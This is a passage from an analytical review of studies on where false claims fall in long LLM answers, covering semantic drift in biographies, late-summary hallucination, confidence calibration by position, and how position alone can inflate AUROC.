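These gains are large, and Li and colleagues present SHARS as a way to keep errors from accumulating, but it would raise precision even if errors never spread, because it removes false claims. Suppose a filter deleted 60% of the unsupported claims and 20% of the supported ones from the ordinary answers after the model had finished writing them. The average answer would keep 3.5 unsupported and 7.8 supported claims, for a precision of 69%, which is most of the improvement. Such a filter is realistic, since the detector had an AUROC of 0.73 on another set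 of biographies.

The number of supported claims rose from 9.7 to 11.7, which deletion cannot explain. The increase could come from preventing snowballing or from resampling, in which the model generates again after a rejection and may produce a different fact. SHARS also declined more requests, probably about people on whom the model was least reliable, which would raise the averages for the requests it answered.

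One comparison tests more directly whether errors spread. After rejecting a sentence, SHARS normally leaves it in the context while the model writes the next one, so that the model moves on to something new. The alternative is to delete the sentence and draw another from the same point. Precision was higher when the rejected sentence was left in (69.4%) than when it was deleted (64.8%), the opposite of what we would expect if false sentences readily led to more false sentences.

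This result is weak evidence against strong snowballing. The model answered 91.8% of requests with the rejected sentence left in and 95.6% without it, so it may have skipped more of the hard ones when the sentence stayed. When the researchers turned off rewriting, precision was instead lower with the rejected sentence left in (73.5%, compared with 76.2% without it), but the model answered more requests (54.4%, compared with 40.1%). In both comparisons, the version that answered fewer requests was more precise. The detector also checks the next sentence, so it could have removed some of the errors that a rejected sentence caused.

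A cleaner test would apply the same detector to the same requests, once during writing and once after the model had finished. If both versions answered the same requests and deleted text at the same threshold, any difference in the precision of later sentences would come from what the model had in its context while writing them.

SHARS needs about 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary text generation. Like other sampling-based methods, it also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

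*Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes rating the reliability of each step a reasoning model takes and including only reliable content in the final answer. This keeps a doubtful step out of the answer, but the model may already have based later steps on it.

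## Position in the answer: where false claims fall and how well they are detected

If false claims tend to come late in an answer, a reader short of time could check the end first, and a program could stop the model early. Position also complicates tests of confidence scores, because a score that simply falls from the first claim to the last can appear to detect false claims even if it does not distinguish a true claim from a false one beside it.

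### Semantic drift in biographies

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, use the term semantic drift for text that becomes less relevant, coherent or true as it continues. To measure it, they split an answer of N claims after claim k and calculate

SD(k) = ½ × (share of true claims among the first k + share of false claims among the other N − k)

An answer's semantic drift score is the highest value at any split, and the drift point is the split with that value. The score is 1 if every true claim comes before every false one. In the invented biography, where only claims 2 and 5 are true, the best split comes after claim 2. Half of the claims before the split are true and two thirds of those after it are false, so the score is the average of these fractions, 0.58.

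*Know When to Stop: A Study of Semantic Drift in Text Generation* examines biographies of 500 people written by Llama 2 70B, with the claims checked by a version of FActScore. The texts averaged 44 claims, of which 44.6% were true. The study's drift score measures how cleanly a text divides into true claims followed by false ones, and the drift point is where that division is clearest. The average score was 0.78, and in 37% of texts the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims. Fewer than 7% of texts contained ten true claims before the first false one. Six other models, including GPT-4, had average drift scores between 0.77 and 0.79, although their share of true claims ranged from 25% to 54%.

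A score of 0.78 sounds high because Spataru and colleagues expect about 0.5 when true and false claims are mixed without any order. But choosing the best split for each text raises the score even then. Take two true claims (T) and two false ones (F), which can come in six orders:

| Order | Drift score |
|---|---|
| TTFF | 1.00 |
| TFTF | 0.83 |
| TFFT | 0.83 |
| FTTF | 0.83 |
| FTFT | 0.50 |
| FFTT | 0.17 |

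If all six are equally likely, the average is 0.69.

A single easy claim at the start can also produce a high score. The pipeline extracts claims such as "Iggy Azalea was born", which is hard to get wrong. If a text has average precision and its first claim is true, splitting it after that claim gives a score of about (1 + 0.55)/2, or 0.78, whatever the order of the rest. This can't explain every high score, because 45% of texts still scored above 0.75 when the researchers required at least three claims on each side of the split.

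The early drift points are also partly an effect of the method. A share based on one or two claims is often 0 or 1, while a share based on twenty is usually close to the average. For claims in random order, the variance of the score at a split after claim k of N is proportional to 1/k + 1/(N − k). With 44 claims, the variance is 11 times as large after the first claim as in the middle, so splits near either end often have the highest score by chance. Spataru and colleagues found that drift points gathered at both ends of the texts, but more were in the first tenth than in the last, which chance alone would not explain if about half of the claims are true.

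They also ran a permutation test on the texts that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total. For each text, they shuffled the true and false labels 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version scored as high as the real one. The average share was below 0.02 according to the main text and below 0.02% according to the appendix.

Even the larger figure is strong evidence that the order was not random. With random orders, these shares would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and only the lowest 4% of texts would average 0.02. However, the test shuffled individual claims, and claims cut from the same false sentence are often all false. A real text would therefore have longer runs of false claims than a shuffled one even if its sentences were in random order, so shuffling whole sentences would be a fairer test.

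The examples suggest several causes. One text correctly called Steve Cummins a rugby league player, then falsely said he had played for Great Britain. Because this error came straight after the true claim, facts exhaustion explains it better than snowballing does. The text later invented clubs for him, which may partly follow from the first mistake. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly called her a former flight attendant, then added "former actress", "former model" and finally "former Miss World", as if the model were stuck repeating the phrase. In a long and mostly accurate biography of the actor Matthew Perry, the errors came near the end and were close to the truth. For example, it said he had attended a university where he had only intended to enroll.

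For less well-known people, the scores formed a high group and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model either had learned a few facts about the person and then made false claims after stating them, or had such vague information that it mixed true and false claims from the start.

### Stopping before the false claims

If the true claims come first, cutting a text short should raise its precision. Spataru and colleagues compared several ways of deciding where to cut.

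| Method | Claims per text | Factual precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 42% |
| Stop when ending the text is among the five likeliest next tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 43% |
| Stop when agreement with new samples drops | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46% |
| Pick the best of five versions of each sentence, and stop when agreement drops | 17.1 | 67.2% | 54% |

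Stopping at the true drift point removed 92% of the false claims, but it also removed 58% of the true ones. No program could do this in practice, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are true. Choosing the stopping point with that knowledge also inflates the measured benefit. In the example with six random orders, stopping at the drift point (the earlier one if two splits tie) would raise average precision from 50% to 69%, even though position is unrelated to truth in that example.

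The rule based on ending the text gives better evidence about position because it uses no information about truth. Of the claims it kept, 58% were true, compared with 38% of those it cut, so the first part of these texts was more accurate than the rest.

Stopping when agreement drops gave higher precision for about the same number of claims. This method compares each sentence with three newly sampled biographies and stops when a sentence matches them much less closely than the first sentence did. Part of its advantage comes from detecting doubtful sentences, so its 67.6% precision does not measure the effect of position alone. By contrast, average token entropy and sentence likelihood had little correlation with a sentence's accuracy.

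Whether losing information is acceptable depends on the use. Someone who needs a reliable date for a reference book may prefer the shortened text's ten claims at 82% precision to the full text's 44 at 45%. Someone looking for leads to check might want all 44, because about 20 of them are true, compared with about eight in the shortened text.

The researchers also tried to correct the model partway through a text by letting it query a separate question-answering system. With one question per text, precision was 43.9%, slightly lower than with none. They attribute the failure largely to the model's inability to handle that system's wrong answers, so the result provides little evidence about whether correct information partway through would help.

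### The last fifth of a summary

Summaries tend to become less faithful to the document at the end, even though the model has the facts in its prompt and so should not run out of them as it might in a biography. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found this with four models in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. They asked for summaries of up to 30% of the document's length and divided each into five equal parts. An automatic checker compared every claim with one piece of the document at a time and kept the highest score, where 1 means that the document fully supports the claim.

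The table shows the average scores for Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about which model's scores fell the most. Its main text says Llama's fell from 0.76 to 0.61, but its appendix lists those scores for GPT-4o mini and different ones for Llama. The table uses the appendix's figures because they show Llama's scores staying level for four parts and then dropping, as they did in another of the paper's experiments.

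Mistral 7B is the exception in the paper, but only for long summaries. The last part of its long summaries scored about the same as the earlier parts, or slightly higher, at six of the eight document lengths. It scored lower at the other two, which include the 8,000-token articles in the table. In its summaries of 100 to 200 words, the last part scored below the average of the first four parts at seven of the eight lengths.

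Except for GPT-4o mini's, which decline steadily, these scores stay roughly level for the first four fifths of the summary and then drop by 5 to 9 points. If each error made the next one more likely, the decline would probably be more gradual, so the cause may be how summaries end. A closing sentence often draws a general conclusion from several passages, and a checker that compares it with one piece of the document at a time could give it a low score even if the document as a whole supports it.

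Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries with human summaries of news articles to check whether the drop is normal for summaries. The human summaries scored lower in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. This suggests that summaries need not get worse at the end, but the human ones were news highlights, which don't need a concluding sentence.

The study's explanation is that as a model writes, it pays more attention to its earlier output and less to the document. In Llama, the average attention weight for the final sentence was nearly four times that for the first or middle sentence. In Mistral, the three were similar. This matches the difference between the two models in long summaries, but it is a correlation based on only two models. The final sentence also has the most earlier output to draw on, and nobody tested whether changing the attention weights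 changes the errors.

The results of one attempted remedy, AdaCAD, are some evidence against this explanation. AdaCAD is meant to keep the model's output closer to the document. It raised Llama's average over the first four parts from 0.74 to 0.80 but left the last part at 0.64. If too little influence from the document had caused the drop, AdaCAD should have helped most at the end.

Summarizing the document in separate chunks of 2,048 tokens and then merging the results worked better. It raised the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75 and nearly removed the difference from the other parts. This may be because writing short pieces from short sources avoids the problem, or because merging produces a different kind of ending.

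### Short answers without a decline

Unlike studies that find more errors at later positions, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) found no systematic rise in the share of false claims towards the end of answers. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, they grouped Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from WildHallucinations (called WildHallu in the atomic calibration study) by length and plotted the share of false claims against relative position.

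The detectors did not get worse at later positions either. One, INTRA, is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it processes a claim. The other asks the model for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". Their AUROCs over all claims were almost the same (0.735 and 0.738). INTRA did better at most positions in answers of up to six claims, and the second detector did better at several early and late positions in answers of seven to twelve. Both judged each claim without the rest of the answer, so these results apply only to stand-alone confidence. In-context confidence could still get worse as the preceding text grows.

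The main limitation of this analysis is that the answers were short. Too few had more than twelve claims for statistically significant comparisons between the detectors at any position. The whole set had 46,605 claims from 7,917 questions, or about six per question, compared with 44 per text in Spataru and colleagues' study.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed 21% of the claims because a checker could not understand them out of context. One was "He rose to international fame," which does not name anyone. Claims like this may be more common later in an answer, once the model has introduced its subject and started using pronouns. If so, the filter removed more late claims than early ones, which may have changed the error rates.

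The difference between the studies could come from the model, the task or the length. The model alone can't explain it, because Llama 3.1 8B had a clear decline in summaries but not in short factual answers.

Answer length could plausibly explain why the two studies' results differ for factual answers. GPT-4o's biographies had about 12 claims per 100 words, so a 12-claim answer would be about 100 words long. Zhao and colleagues measured the decline between 100 and 500 words, and most of that range is longer than Vazhentsev and colleagues' short and medium answers.

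The task probably matters too. Biographies tend to begin with a person's profession and nationality, which are easy to know, and then move on to details. In a summary, every claim has a source in the prompt, but the end may contain a general conclusion. The same downward curve could therefore have different causes in the two tasks. Varying task and length separately, with the same model and topics, would show whether it does, but nobody seems to have done this.

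Results from artificial tasks suggest that accuracy falls as an answer gets longer, then levels off. In the DNA task of *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the model replaces each letter of a sequence with the letter it pairs with. After adjusting for earlier errors, the researchers estimated that accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as the model wrote more letters, with 95% of the fall coming within the first 67. Without the adjustment, the fall was 50 points, so earlier errors accounted for only a small part of it.

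The association with length is much stronger here than in biographies, where Zhao and colleagues found none over a few hundred words. Unlike writing a biography, copying a long sequence requires the model to keep its place. The study did not vary length experimentally either, so the figure does not establish that length was the cause.

### Confidence scores that rise, fall or dip

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also divided each answer into five equal parts and averaged the confidence in each. When the researchers asked the model about its claims, using either P(True) or a rating from 0 to 10, its confidence fell from the beginning of the answer to the end. Confidence measured by agreement between samples was lowest in the middle. Earlier work cited in the study found that confidence based on token probabilities rises as a long text continues.

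Token probabilities can rise without greater certainty about the facts, because longer preceding text narrows down the names, topics and phrasing that are likely to follow. In the invented biography, "polymers" becomes more probable once the text contains "chemist" and "chemistry prize", even though the claim it appears in is false.

The researchers explain the dip in sampling agreement by how answers are structured. Models often open with a general introduction and close with a general conclusion, such as saying that the person made a significant impact in their field. Other sampled answers tend to contain similar statements, so agreement on them is high. The middle has more specific claims about the person's life and career, and these may differ from sample to sample. Agreement then falls because the samples cover different subjects, even if the model has learned all the facts.

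One way to remove this effect is to ignore samples that do not mention a claim and count only those that support or contradict it. The study tried this, but it made the scores much worse at separating true claims from false ones. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.64. Whether other samples mention a claim therefore seems to be useful evidence of whether it is true, perhaps because a model repeats well-known facts more often than invented ones.

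The study reports average confidence for each part of an answer but not precision, the share of claims that are true, so we can't tell from it which of the three patterns is right. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Precision fell over the length of GPT-4o's biographies, which fits the fall in confidence when researchers ask the model directly. But Vazhentsev and colleagues found no fall in precision for Llama 3.1 8B on WildHallucinations, one of the question sets in the atomic calibration study. If precision is level there, a steady fall in confidence would mean that the scores are too high at the start, too low at the end, or both.

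The size of the change in confidence matters as well as its direction. Suppose precision falls from 95% to 90% over an answer while average confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.3, so calibration becomes much worse, even though a graph of confidence alone would look reassuring.

### Calibration error by position

Few published figures show how calibration error varies with position in an answer, and there seem to be none for ordinary factual answers. The closest come from *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, which tested more than 50 models on six tasks that each have a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices or listing the words of a certain kind in a text. With average token probability as the confidence measure, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the beginning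 of the output to above 0.5 near the end.

Recalibration reversed the trend. The expected calibration error (ECE) started high, dropped quickly and stayed low for most of the output. To recalibrate, the researchers sorted the raw scores into bins and replaced each score with the share of correct items in its bin, measured on a separate set of outputs.

A simple hypothetical case can produce both patterns. Suppose raw confidence is always 0.90, and 70% of items in the first tenth of the output are correct, but only 35% of the rest are. Overall, 38.5% are correct, so recalibration replaces every score with 0.385.

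| | First tenth | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Calibration error, raw confidence of 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Calibration error, recalibrated to 0.385 | 0.315 | 0.035 |

The raw score gets worse only because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. The recalibrated score fits the average item, and because most items come later, it is too low for the early ones. A single correction for the whole answer therefore cannot be right everywhere if accuracy changes with position and the raw score does not reflect the change. A separate correction for each part would solve this but needs enough checked claims from every part.

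The study's figures may overstate the decline in accuracy. The researchers compared each item with the correct one at the same place in the sequence, so if a model skips the tenth item and gets everything else right, all the later items may count as wrong. In a biography, by contrast, leaving out one fact does not make the others false. A more flexible matching method changed the results for some tasks, but the researchers kept the strict one because they considered it more realistic.

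AI agents can show the opposite trend. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent repeatedly estimated its chance of completing the whole task. Its average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, and its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The agent completed 31% of the tasks. Both ECEs equal the gap between average confidence and this success rate, so calibration improved because the agent became less overconfident overall.

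An agent's first and final estimates are about the same outcome, and it makes the final one with the results of its work available. Each new claim in a biography is about a different fact. By the last claim, the model has written more text but, unless it looks something up, has received no new evidence about whether that claim is true.

### A score that knows only the position

Most studies calculate AUROC by pooling the claims from all answers. If later claims are more often false, a score can get a high AUROC without containing any information about individual claims.

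Suppose that every answer has ten claims, that 10% of the first five are false and that 30% of the last five are. A program gives each of the first five a confidence of 0.9 and each of the last five 0.7, without reading them. For every ten claims, there will be on average:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Last five | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

A randomly chosen true claim comes from the first half with a probability of 4.5/8, or 0.5625. For a false claim, the probability is 0.5/2, or 0.25. A true claim gets the higher score if it comes from the first half and the false one from the second. If both come from the same half, they tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

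0.5625 × 0.75 + ½ × (0.5625 × 0.25 + 0.4375 × 0.75) = 0.66

The program is also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are true, as are 70% of those scored 0.7.

A detector that does examine the claims might flag half of the false ones and 20% of the true ones, wherever they are in the answer. The two methods have almost the same AUROC over the whole answer, but their AUROCs differ when each half is measured separately.

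| Score | AUROC, all claims | AUROC, first half | AUROC, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detector | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The position-only score has some use. A reader with time to check half of the claims would find three quarters of the false ones by checking the last five. But the score can't show which of those five to doubt, and it would pick out the same positions in every answer.

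In real answers, the advantage from position is probably smaller. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a precision of 94.5% in the first 100 words of GPT-4o's 500-word biographies and about 89.5% in the rest. If claims are evenly spread, knowing only which part a claim comes from would give an AUROC of 0.55. For Llama 2 70B, the rule based on ending the text split claims into a group in which 58% were true and a group in which 38% were true, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. Both AUROCs are low, but researchers often compare methods that differ by only a few hundredths.

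This matters when comparing tests with and without the preceding text. A model that judges a claim with the whole answer in its context has information about the claim's position that it would lack if given the claim alone. If its confidence falls later in the answer for any reason, context could raise the pooled AUROC without making the model better at recognizing false claims. This could explain part of the gain from context in the atomic calibration study, although the study's prompts may not always have included the answer.

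Methods that carry uncertainty forward from earlier claims have a similar problem. In IUQ, later claims tend to get higher uncertainty scores regardless of their content. But the running-total version, which depended most on position, did worse than carrying no uncertainty forward, so position probably did not cause the small gain from exponential decay. Scoring claims by position alone would have tested this directly.

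Differences in topic can mislead in the same way as differences in position. If the first five claims in the example are replaced with claims about well-known people, and the last five with claims about obscure people, a score based only on how famous the person is again gets 0.66. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed the effect of position by comparing claims at the same position in different answers, but topic can still affect that comparison. Comparing claims within one answer removes the effect of topic but leaves the effect of position.

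Confidence scores can look much weaker when items are compared only with others in the same answer. In the tasks with a single correct output, the within-answer AUROC for individual items was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, and the lower end of that range is about what guessing would give. The scores were based mainly on token probabilities and the tasks were not factual questions, so the figures for biographies may differ.

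A stricter test would compare only claims from the same part of the same answer, but this leaves few comparisons. A biography with 40 claims, four of them false, has 4 × 36 = 144 pairs of a true and a false claim. If each false claim is in a different fifth of the answer, only 4 × 7 = 28 pairs remain. Researchers would need several times as many checked answers to get equally precise results. A less demanding option is to have the model answer each question several times and compare claims at similar positions across those answers, which keeps the topic the same.

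Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest giving future detectors each claim's position and the length of the answer as additional inputs. This could make the detectors more useful, since position can be evidence of whether a claim is true. They would also need to be compared with the position-only score, because a detector trained on long biographies might learn little more than to rate later claims as less likely to be true.
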